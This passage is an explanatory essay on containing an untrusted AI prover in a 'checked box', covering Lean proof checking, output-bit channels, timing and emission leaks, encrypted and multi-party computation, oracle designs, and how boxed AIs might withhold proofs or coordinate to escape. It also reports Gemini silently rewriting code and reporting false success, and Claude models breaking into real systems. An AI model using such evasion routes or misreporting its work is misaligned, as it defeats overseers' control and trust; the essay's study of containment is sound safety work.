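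Another clause excludes the number 1, where zeta has no value in ordinary mathematics. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which gives zeta a value of about −0.977 at 1. The mathematician David Loeffler left this clause out of his first version, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Loeffler and Michael Stoll write that the statement would have been "trivially false" if the artificial value had been 0, but since it isn't, the clause made no difference.

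According to *The Twenty Lines*, a person has to read about twenty lines to know what the Riemann release proves. Those lines use terms that Mathlib defines using other terms, which have definitions of their own. When Sutherland exported the statements without their proofs, the file held 51,692 definitions and other declarations. Experts have checked the important ones, and many other theorems depend on them, so an error would probably have shown up. If a box's operators wrote new definitions for a new question, those definitions would not have been tested in this way.

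Proofs about software have a wider gap between the statement proved and what people care about. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* gives the example of a proof that a translated program behaves like the original, provided the original eventually stops. If nobody has shown that it stops, the proof may be useless. The paper also describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberately planted flaw. Gemini rewrote the program without the flaw, didn't say so, tested the new version and reported success.

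*who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is about compressing data and then decompressing it. The theorems were sound, but an investigation later found two bugs. One, which could make the program unavailable, was in a part that no theorem covered. The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct.

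AI-written "proofs" of famous problems have also used empty statements. In a July 2025 thread in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), members of the Lean community examined a supposed proof of the Collatz conjecture that did not compile and relied on 2 being at most 3/2. One of them called it worse than earlier AI-written files, which had at least compiled but stated only a trivial definition. Anyone who checked only whether Lean reported an error would have accepted the earlier files.

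Buzzard listed four questions to ask in such cases eight days before the release of the Riemann proof. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The first is whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it. The others are whether the files build without errors, whether they prove that theorem and not a different one, and whether the proof passes only because of a kernel bug. Programs can do most of the checking for the last three. Comparator, for example, takes a short file with the theorem and a blank where the proof should be, and checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem from permitted axioms. A separate program made the same comparison for the Riemann proof and got the same result.

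A person still has to answer the first question. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. In a checked box, the operators write the theorem themselves, so the prover cannot plant a mistake in it. One reader of *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* follows a similar rule when working with AI, writing the main statements with as little AI help as possible so that any errors are accidental. But a hostile prover can still find an accidental error and choose whether to exploit it.

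### Trusting the axioms

Even with a correct checker and a correctly formalized statement, a 1 is trustworthy only if the axioms are. Logicians have been wrong about axioms before. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system in 1901, and Jean-Yves Girard later found one in an early version of the type theory from which Rocq and Lean descend. Both systems were only a few years old. No one has found a contradiction in ZF in about a century of use, which is good evidence that it is consistent, but all of that evidence comes from human mathematicians, and the prover might search much further.

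In the 2010 discussion, Christiano accepted that nobody can prove a proof system secure without assuming anything. He wrote that he very strongly believed Peano arithmetic (PA) to be consistent, and added, "I am OK risking the universe on that assertion." Alice takes a larger risk by trusting ZF, which can prove that PA is consistent. Lean's logic assumes even more, roughly ZF with the axiom of choice and some very large infinite sets.

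If the theorem is that a program halts, the operators also rely on the formal system being sound about halting. They can reduce the risk by requiring a proof in the weakest system that might contain one, such as PA, and moving to ZF only if they get a 0. A hostile prover could force that move by withholding the PA proof, and would have good reason to do so if it knew of a contradiction in ZF.

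## The channel out of the box: isolation, timing and the single bit

A prover that withholds a proof in PA to push the operators towards ZF influences them through a single digit. One way to measure this influence is to count the prover's options. A choice among k options, such as k valid proofs, carries log<sub>2</sub> k bits. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, can hold 16,000 bits.

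If the prover could set the box's digit freely, it could send one bit per question. A correct checker often reduces this, because the prover's only choice is then whether to withhold a proof it could submit.

### Asking more than one question

A prover that can prove m out of n theorems can produce 2<sup>m</sup> reply patterns. Suppose the operators ask about three theorems and the prover can prove the first and the third. It can produce 101, 100, 001 and 000, but no pattern with a 1 in the middle. If it can prove all n, it can produce all 2<sup>n</sup> patterns, or 1,048,576 for twenty theorems.

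Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, too little for an argument or a threat. The danger comes from how the operators act on the answers. If they choose each theorem after seeing the last answer, the prover affects what they ask. There is one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on. A plan for twenty questions can therefore contain 1,048,575 different theorems, far more than the operators could check for safety. A prover that could predict the plan could steer them to a theorem that suited it by withholding proofs.

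Fixing a list of twenty theorems in advance prevents this. The operators can examine all twenty, and no answer changes what they ask next. The prover can still choose among up to about a million patterns of answers, so the operators should also decide in advance how they will use each answer. If each answer settles a separate decision, and the decisions don't affect one another, the operators have only forty outcomes to consider. They could instead release a single digit for the whole list, which is 1 only if every theorem has a valid proof. That leaves two outcomes, but one missing proof makes the digit 0 even if the other nineteen theorems have valid proofs.

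The bit-by-bit search for a proof cannot use a fixed list, because each question contains the bits found so far.

Repeated attempts also count as questions. In the discussion under Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one reader pointed out that an AI might benefit from staying silent, since its owners might try again with a similar design and more computing power. Another compared the AI to a dictator's captive inventor who keeps asking for materials and showing prototypes that never quite work. The inventor's strategy depends on reporting progress, which a boxed AI cannot do. But if the operators respond to a 0 by buying a larger computer, the prover gets one by submitting nothing. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs and the computing power for each before the first run.

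A reader in the same discussion suggested adding a simple hardware switch outside the box that passes on only the first bit it receives. A prover that took control of the checker through a bug could then send a false 1 but not a longer message.

### The time of the reply

A one-digit answer can carry many more than one bit if the prover controls when it appears. Suppose the box releases a 1 as soon as it receives a valid proof, at any moment within ten minutes, and an observer can time the release to the nearest millisecond. A prover that has found a proof can submit it at any of 600,000 distinguishable moments or withhold it, so it can send about 19 bits.

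Christiano's fixed reporting time takes this choice away. The time of release must also not depend on how long the check takes, because a prover can make its proof longer or harder to check. The operators could use this schedule:

1. The prover has until a fixed deadline to submit a proof, up to a fixed length.
2. The checker then has a fixed period to run. If it has not finished by the end, the digit is 0.
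3. A clock outside the box releases the digit at a fixed time, even if the checker finished early.

If the operators can distinguish a crash from an ordinary 0, the prover can produce a third outcome, so a crash must also appear as a 0 at the appointed time. The drawback of a fixed answer time is that an easy theorem takes as long as a hard one.

### Lists of safe answers and answers that nobody reads

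Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two other ways to restrict an oracle AI. They assume that at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release, and that release earns it the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle that can say anything will choose such an output.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose from a list of answers that the operators consider safe. The operators might, for instance, estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. The oracle earns a reward for answering well. If it is asked which of m companies' shares will do best next week, and its choice ranks r-th, the reward is (m − r)/(m − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

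The question can be much vaguer than a theorem. For example, to find a promising research project, the operators can fund one project picked by the oracle and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project turns out than the random one, which they can judge subjectively.

One weakness is that an answer can make itself true. If investors buy the shares the oracle names, those shares may do best because it named them. Another weakness arises when operators ask for several answers in a row. Suppose they think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle, but if they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message.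 For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke require an oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

A checked box meets their condition for 1s, because the checker confirms each 1 before the operators ask anything else. But nothing confirms a 0, so provers can still encode a pattern in the answers by withholding proofs.

The *counterfactual oracle* can give answers of any length. Before anyone reads an answer, a random process determines whether it stays hidden, which happens in a small share of cases, say 1%. An automatic system records the hidden answer, later compares it with what happened in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In the other cases, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read the answer. The oracle is rewarded only if nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader.

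The reward must favour honest estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation. One such rule subtracts the square of the error. If a share price is equally likely to end at 100 or 120, an answer of 110 loses 100 points either way, while an answer of 100 loses either 0 or 400, an average of 200.

A test of the design used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the network's prediction was published, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that number raised the profit to 7.8. A network rewarded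 for the accuracy of its published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5, the only number that would still be correct after publication.

The automatic system also needs something to measure, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. When an answer is hidden, the operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and describe a world in which people read the second one's answer.

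| | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle | Checked box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | One answer from a safe list | An answer of any length | One digit |
| Suitable questions | Those with a short list of answers and a later way to score them | Those that an automatic system can score | Whether a theorem has a proof |
| Reason to believe the answer | The oracle wants the reward | The oracle wants the reward | The checker confirmed the proof, if the digit is 1 |
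| If the AI does not care about the reward | The answer may be false, but it comes from the list | The answer may be false and manipulative | A 1 is still correct |

Unlike a checked box, both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs can handle questions about the world and give the AI a reason to answer. But both rely on the AI wanting the reward its designers intended, and a design meant for an AI with unknown goals has little basis for assuming that. The low-bandwidth oracle is less affected if the assumption fails, because its list still limits what the AI can say.

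### Why a filter for harm is not enough

Operators who want longer answers might prefer to filter the AI's output so that only harmless text reaches its readers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that in some cases no efficient filter can do this.

Their proofs use *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that go into writing an innocent-looking prompt. A large language model has time to recover and solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, and it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The result for outputs is stronger. For some models and kinds of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it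 runs for longer than the model.

These are worst-case results. They show that, if time-lock puzzles exist, some models defeat every efficient filter placed outside them. Filters may still work well enough on the models people use, but an operator who expects the AI to be hostile has to plan for the worst case.

Checking a formal proof is easier than judging whether a text is harmful, because logicians designed formal proofs so that a simple program can check them. The harm a text might do depends on its readers and on what happens later, and no one has a short list of rules for judging it. The box still has to destroy the proofs it accepts, because a valid proof can hide a message.

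### How a computer leaks

Counting the prover's choices only helps if the digit is all that leaves the box. But a running computer's heat and radio emissions vary with the calculation. Even without a network connection, a program could alternate heavy and light work to make the computer's power use rise and fall in a pattern that a nearby device might detect.

Even a perfect code does not prevent such leaks. During the Second World War, the American military encrypted messages with the 131-B2, which used a method nobody can break mathematically. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that whenever the machine ran, spikes appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. The spikes revealed the original message.

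According to *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026), a LessWrong post by Terrisse, researchers have confirmed hidden channels from isolated computers at distances of up to 87.5 metres. Some of these channels work through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block electromagnetic fields.

Isolation can also fail for much simpler reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described tests in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet. The models had been told that the setting was a simulation, but they broke into real systems.

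### Running the prover under encryption

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed making these leaks harmless by encrypting everything the computer handles. The proposal relies on *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can read it.

As a small example of calculating with hidden numbers, suppose the secret key is the pair (7, 12) and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count.

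1. To encrypt a 1, draw a random pair, say (3, 5), and combine it with the key: 3 × 7 + 5 × 12 = 81. Add a small random error, say 2, and then add 50 because the bit is 1. (For a 0, add nothing.) The total is 133, which becomes 33. The encrypted bit is (3, 5) together with 33.
2. To decrypt it, work out 81 from the key and subtract it from 33. The result is −48, or 52 modulo 100. This is close to 50, so the bit was 1. A result close to 0 or 100 would have meant 0.
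3. Encrypt another 1 with the pair (4, 1) and the error −1. This gives 28 + 12 − 1 + 50 = 89.
4. Someone without the key can now add the two encrypted bits and get (7, 6) together with 22. With the key, 7 × 7 + 6 × 12 is 121, or 21, and 22 − 21 = 1. This is close to 0, so the sum decrypts to 0.

Adding two encrypted bits computes their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying them computes their AND, which is harder to do. These two operations are enough to build any program. Each operation makes the errors in the encrypted data grow, and the result would decrypt wrongly if they grew too large, so the computer has to keep refreshing the data. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to do this for programs of any length.

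Without the random errors, anyone who knew what some of the encrypted bits stood for could find the key by solving ordinary equations. Finding the key despite the errors is the *learning with errors* problem (LWE). No one knows a fast way to do this when the key has hundreds of numbers.

Applied to a checked box, Christiano's scheme works as follows.

1. The operators create a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key for decrypting. They keep the secret key far from the computer that will run the prover.
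2. They encrypt the prover's code and everything it needs, including the theorem.
3. An ordinary program runs the encrypted code for a fixed number of steps and produces an encrypted string of fixed length. The operators then delete the prover.
4. They run the checker on that string, still under encryption, and get an encrypted 1 or 0.
5. They decrypt that one bit and destroy the rest.

In Christiano's own version, the AI had to write a new, certifiably friendly AI, and there was another stage. If the decrypted bit was 1, the operators would run the new AI under encryption too and decrypt its message.

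The argument that this is safe is by contradiction. Suppose the prover could do something noticeable, such as making the computer's temperature rise and fall in a pattern. Then an observer without the key could tell the encrypted prover from an encrypted harmless program of the same length. If the encryption is secure, no one with realistic computing power can do that, so the prover has no such effect.

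A reader objected that the AI might pause its calculation to signal in a kind of Morse code. Christiano replied that an encrypted program cannot pause. The computer performs the same operations in the same order whatever the encrypted data are, so the method removes the timing channel as well.

Another reader asked whether the AI could use the public key to encrypt random strings until it found one whose encrypted form looked like a message. Christiano answered that the encryption also uses random numbers hidden from the AI, so the AI cannot predict what its output looks like from outside.

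### What encryption leaves unprotected

The secret key could still leak, because the computer that uses it to decrypt the final bit gives off radiation like any other. If the bit is 0, a curious operator might also use the key to decrypt the failed output and see what the AI had written. Christiano hoped for a restricted key that could open only outputs that had passed the test. He was confident that cryptographers could work this out, but he did not have such a key.

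Some readers thought an AI could influence its operators without sending a message. It might create humanlike minds inside the box, and operators who foresaw this might feel unable to switch it off. Christiano answered that if an AI could influence people through their consciences without a message, it could do so before anyone had built it, and that running it under encryption was no worse than having its code lying around. A reader replied that people would feel the pressure more strongly once the AI was running. That seems right, but it is a reason not to run the AI at all, and a wider channel would make the problem worse.

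The greatest practical obstacle is the slowdown. An encrypted program cannot save time by skipping unneeded work, as a normal program does, because that would reveal which work was unneeded. To read one hidden location in memory, for example, a simple design has to process every location. Christiano guessed in 2010 that ordinary programs would run a couple of billion times slower when encrypted, though he thought a concerted effort might reduce that to about a hundred times.

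More recent estimates put the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. At those rates, an hour's search for a proof would take between six weeks and 114 years. On the same hardware, the fastest check of the Riemann proof would take between two days and six years instead of about three minutes. Even with specialised chips, encrypted programs would run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, according to an optimistic forecast.

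Christiano later wrote that the cryptography in the post was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or considered it interesting.

### The lattice results of November 2026

According to the security company Zellic, most homomorphic encryption schemes rely on LWE or a variant of it. LWE is a problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, whose extra algebraic properties make encryption more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The LWE variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE use structured lattices.

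On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some Ring-LWE and Module-LWE problems much faster than expected as the problems grow. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that, in theory, these problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm is too slow to use.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly n<sup>log n</sup> when the lattice has a fixed *rank*, or number of structured components, and each component has size n. For n = 1,024, this is about 2<sup>100</sup>, compared with 2<sup>1,024</sup> for a search whose running time doubles each time n increases by one. The expression leaves out constants, which are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even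 the weakest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations.

CIRG assessed those standards but not homomorphic encryption, so the consequences for an encrypted box must be inferred. Homomorphic schemes look more exposed in one respect, because the new algorithm's advantage grows with component size. Efficient homomorphic schemes commonly use sizes in the thousands or tens of thousands, while the US standards use 256 to 1,024. The resources needed for the attack also rise steeply with the rank, as Aaronson added in an update quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. This gives homomorphic schemes based on Ring-LWE little protection, because their rank is very low. Still, nobody has shown a practical attack on them.

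The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer, and the prover would run on an ordinary one. Christiano made this point in 2010, when a reader asked how he could be sure the AI was not a quantum one. The more realistic danger is that an outsider keeps a copy of the encrypted data, decrypts it years later, and releases whatever message the prover left in it. The operators can reduce that risk by destroying the data after each run.

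They could also use plain LWE on generic lattices, though this would be somewhat slower. Anthropic found no better attack on these with either kind of computer, and other results it published the same day strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security.

CIRG's assessment also mentions attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They stem from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the hardest SAT problems take to solve. In principle these attacks matter more for a boxed AI, since it would not need a quantum computer to use them. But their running time is only slightly less than exponential, so larger keys should restore most of the lost security, though they would slow the box down further.

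### Boxes without a hard mathematical problem

Terrisse wanted a box that would stay secure even if someone could solve every such problem. In December 2023, Terrisse planned to use a quantum form of homomorphic encryption, devised by Min Liang and meant to provide *perfect secrecy*, in which the encrypted data reveal nothing about the original, however much computing power the observer has. Programs would run at most three times slower, and a proof assistant would verify the method. Terrisse still put the probability that a superintelligence would find a flaw in such a box at about 95%, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it.

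Four months later Terrisse found one without any such help. *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* describes an operation that flips one bit if another bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing. In Liang's scheme, the encrypted data changed exactly when the operation flipped the first bit, so anyone watching could work out the second. Likewise, a program that repeated itself every two steps produced encrypted data that also repeated every two steps. Terrisse's repair covered only some of the operations that a general program needs.

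In a July 2026 post, Terrisse replaces homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, a technique from the 1980s. The operators split every piece of secret data among three computers so that no single computer's share reveals anything about it.

To share the number 4, working modulo 11, they choose a random straight line that has the value 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x. The computers receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 2. One computer's value gives no information about the number, since a line through that point could have any value at 0. Two computers could combine their values to find the line, and so the 4.

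Now suppose they also share the number 5 with the line 5 + 2x, whose values are 7, 9 and 0. Each computer adds its two numbers, giving 3, 8 and 2. These lie on the line 9 + 5x, which equals 9 at x = 0. The computers have added 4 and 5 without any of them knowing either number or the result.

Multiplication takes more work, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola. The computers exchange messages to replace it with a new random line that has the same value at 0. With addition and multiplication they can run any program, including a prover followed by a checker. At the end, they combine only their shares of the output digit.

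Terrisse's demonstration ran the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, about three times slower than normal. But all three "computers" were parts of a single program on one machine. Terrisse recommends keeping real computers at least a kilometre apart. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel that far, and the computers must wait for a signal each time a multiplication depends on the result of an earlier multiplication. A trillion such steps in a row would add about 39 days. Independent multiplications can share a single wait, so the slowdown varies greatly with the program.

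This method depends on the computers staying separate instead of on the difficulty of a lattice problem. If one receiver picked up emissions from two of them, the combined signal could reveal what the prover was computing, and the prover could use it to send a message. Adding computers makes this harder, since with seven an observer would need the shares of four. The operators would then have seven sites to guard, linked by cables that must carry only the protocol's messages.

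## Whether the prover will answer: rewards, silence and coordination

A prover can withhold a proof even if its box leaks nothing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue argued that if an AI always tries its best, its owners can extract a whole solution by asking about one bit at a time, but that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. The operators therefore need some reason to expect an answer from a machine they distrust, and in 2010 Christiano tried to provide such a reason.

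### A new genie for every question

The genie in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* wants to destroy human civilisation, but it cares even more about its own fate. Its owner can either destroy it or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The owner can also conjure new genies at will, and so puts each question to a new one.

1. The genie has ten minutes to give the filter a proof that meets the owner's conditions.
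2. If the filter reports a valid proof, the owner releases the genie.
3. If it reports none, the owner destroys the genie.

The owner destroys the genie even if no proof exists. One reader pointed out that a genie asked for a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis will therefore be destroyed whatever it does. The policy has to cover this case because the owner cannot tell a genie that cannot find a proof from one that will not submit it. Christiano answered that a genie without a proof has no decision to make, since nothing it says will get past the filter.

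He argues that a genie will be honest because it can deceive its owner only by withholding a proof, and the owner destroys it if it does. A genie that cares about its own fate above everything else will therefore submit a proof whenever it can. The owner never has to detect a lie, because the punishment is based on the filter's output.

For a real machine, Christiano imagined an AI that wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. The operators promise to shut the AI down after it answers and press whichever button it has earned. They can easily keep this promise because there are only two outcomes, and they can check beforehand that they are content with both.

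The LessWrong user jimrandomh described the required preferences as *lexicographic*, meaning that the genie ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, which looks at the second letters only if the first are the same. The genie first compares outcomes by whether it is punished, and considers the fate of humanity only if they are the same in that respect, so no other benefit, however large, can make up for a punishment.

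### When silence pays

Most goals are not lexicographic. Suppose that an AI gains R by answering, counting both the reward and the punishment it avoids. If it withholds its proof, there is a probability p that this later brings it a benefit V, perhaps because the missing answer leads the operators to build something it can exploit. An AI that maximises its expected gain withholds the proof when

pV > R.

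If R is 1 and V is 1,000, the break-even value of p is R/V, or one in a thousand. When p is 0.0005, withholding is worth 0.5, which is less than R, so the AI answers. When p is 0.01, withholding is worth 10, so the AI stays silent. The operators can raise R with a larger reward or a harsher punishment, but V may be as large as control of the world. If V is a billion times R, the AI stays silent even when p is only slightly more than one in a billion.

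Christiano discussed this danger in the original post. An AI might accept the punishment button if it trusted some future AI, whose escape it had made easier, to press its reward button many times. He suggested either making the AI care most about which button is pressed first, so that nothing done later could make up for a punishment, or destroying every trace of what the AI had wanted, so that no later AI would know how to reward it. He thought the second method impractical, because the only ways he could think of to do it involved running the AI on a quantum computer.

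### Genies that act together

Yudkowsky objected that the genies might cooperate without contact, by correctly predicting that they are all in similar situations. They could settle on a *Schelling point*, a choice that people who cannot talk expect each other to make because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go to the main entrance. Yudkowsky added that the genies would not need similar goals, as long as each did better by coordinating.

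Another reader, jsteinhardt, suggested that the genies could all work towards the same Schelling point, the first proof in dictionary order that contains a particular kind of harmful message. In the earlier example with the valid proofs 0110, 0111 and 1010, suppose that only 1010 contains such a message. The genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 can work out that it should stay silent, and the genies asked later can answer truthfully. One genie dies under this plan, and the genies don't have to send each other messages to arrange it.

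Genies that want different things may also cooperate. A reader called nshepperd imagined one genie that wanted paperclips and others that wanted staples, buckets or spoons. They could all steer the owner towards a proof whose hidden message causes someone to build an unboxed AI, which would then pursue a compromise between their goals. Each genie would get less of what it wanted than if it had sole control, but far more than if it stayed in the bottle.

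Suppose a plan like this has a 5% chance of success if twenty genies all withhold their proofs, and fails if any of them answers. Success is worth 1,000 to each genie, and answering is worth 1.

| | The other nineteen answer | The other nineteen withhold |
|---|---|---|
| This genie answers | 1 | 1 |
| This genie withholds | 0 | 50 |

Each genie should do what it expects the others to do, whether that is answering or withholding. Both patterns are stable, and the genies' expectations of each other determine which one the owner gets.

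The LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov argued that one should think of the genies as making a single decision that determines what all of them do. In that case, dividing a request among many genies only raises the stakes without adding security, and the owner might as well let them discuss their answers openly.

Defenders of the scheme replied that the critics had changed the assumptions. jimrandomh pointed out that, with lexicographic preferences, each genie prefers the outcome in which all the genies answer to the one in which all withhold, so the others have nothing to offer it. Christiano said he could let the genies talk freely, since his argument did not depend on keeping them apart. He accepted that nshepperd's plan would defeat the scheme if the genies' goals allowed it, but he listed goals that would not, such as making one paperclip as soon as possible, or making a paperclip before anyone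 makes the first "antipaperclip".

Under the stated assumptions, the defenders had the stronger argument. But jimrandomh also thought that real AIs were very unlikely to satisfy those assumptions. For instance, taking over the universe might let a genie undo its punishment in a way nobody had foreseen, which would give even a genie that put its own fate first a reason to help with a takeover.

The readers also disagreed about how much an isolated genie could know about the others. The LessWrong user cousin_it, who wrote the post on Peano arithmetic and halting, thought a clever AI could probably work out from its own programming that humans walk on two legs and run many AIs in boxes. Someone replied that this might be true of an AI with infinite memory and time, but that it was a bad guide to what a real superintelligence could do.

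### The argument from Newcomb's problem

Christiano first retreated in a note added to the post. He wrote that one could use similar logic to show that a rational AI always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a conclusion he did not accept.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. By the time you choose, the money is either there or not, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. Yet if the predictor is usually right, people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. On average, taking only the closed box pays better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

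The argument that the genies will be honest has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It holds the other genies' decisions fixed and shows that each genie gains by answering. But if the genies predict each other's decisions, a genie may not be able to treat the others' decisions as fixed.

Christiano still thought most of the objections in the comments were misunderstandings, but he admitted he could not prove what a rational agent would do. An AI that wanted its reward button pressed might hold back because it feared it was in a simulation and that someone would press the real button only if the simulated AI held back.

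### Bargains made in ignorance

In April 2012 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme. Dai pointed to a puzzle in his own post, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*.

In the puzzle, an all-knowing being called Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi. Because the digit is odd, Omega gives an AI that wants only paperclips control of a universe that can produce either 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given an AI that wants only staples control of a universe that could produce either 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples.

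The staple AI now asks the paperclip AI to hand over control. It argues that both would have agreed to swap before either of them knew the digit. From that point of view, the swap gives the paperclip AI a 50% chance of 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10<sup>10</sup>. But the paperclip AI has checked the digit and knows that it will get no paperclips if it hands over control.

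Nesov first thought that the paperclip AI should keep everything, since the staple AI has nothing to give in return. Wei Dai asked what the AI should do if it could rewrite itself before it was able to calculate the digit. Nesov wavered, and eventually said he no longer knew the right answer. Wei Dai replied that he was similarly unsure.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes a sharper version of the problem, in which an AI must write a successor that will face a related offer. The successor will be able to calculate the digit, but the AI cannot yet do so. In choosing what to write, the AI is in effect taking or refusing a bet that pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and costs $100 if it is even. If the AI considers both equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so by this calculation it should write a successor that pays the $100 despite proving that the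 digit is even. The post compares this to caring about worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5, and does not settle whether an AI should do it.

The corresponding unknown for the genies is which of them will find a proof. Wei Dai suggested that each might commit to cooperating before it knew whether it would be a winner or a loser.

In one hypothetical case, ten provers work on ten theorems at the same time. Half the theorems have proofs that the provers can find, and the operators hand out all rewards and punishments at the end. If every prover answers when it can, each starts with a 50% chance of a reward. Now suppose that one well-placed 0 would lead the operators into a mistake that would let an AI escape in time to secure the reward for the nine other provers. Until they search, the provers do not know which of them will have to withhold a proof. If they all commit to this plan and are sure it will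 work, each has a 90% chance of a reward.

Even a prover that cares only about its own reward would therefore prefer the plan in advance. The lexicographic preferences that Christiano relied on do not rule this out, so it goes beyond the earlier objections. However, a prover that discovers it is the one that must lose would do better by breaking the agreement. Wei Dai and Nesov could not say whether a very capable AI would keep to it.

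Christiano replied that he had learned much since 2010 and that the scheme did not work. He thought his preceding post, on encrypted boxes, had held up surprisingly well, although he has since said he no longer endorses that idea either. He now thought he had defined the problem too loosely for it to be a real challenge. He suggested studying the same difficulties in settings with "halting oracles or other well-defined magic".

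### Löb's theorem and programs that cooperate

The Arbital dialogue takes a stronger position. Alice says that a boxed AI cannot coordinate with future AIs, and Bob answers that it can, adding "we have proof thereof". He does not name the proof, but he is probably referring to a result in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014), which Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote with four others. The paper studies programs that can read each other's code.

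In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 0.

When players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing, a program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will cooperate, but changing a single character in one will make them defect. A program called FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

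When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Both searches succeed, even though each bot's action depends on the other's, because PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ (Löb's theorem).

It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose that PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".
2. Add not-φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves "PA does not prove φ", since otherwise φ would be true.
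3. If PA does not prove φ, then adding not-φ to it causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So adding not-φ to PA leads to a contradiction, which means that PA proves φ.

Take two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

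1. From the two programs' code, PA can prove "if PA proves B, then A" and "if PA proves A, then B".
2. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves each of them separately.
3. So PA proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

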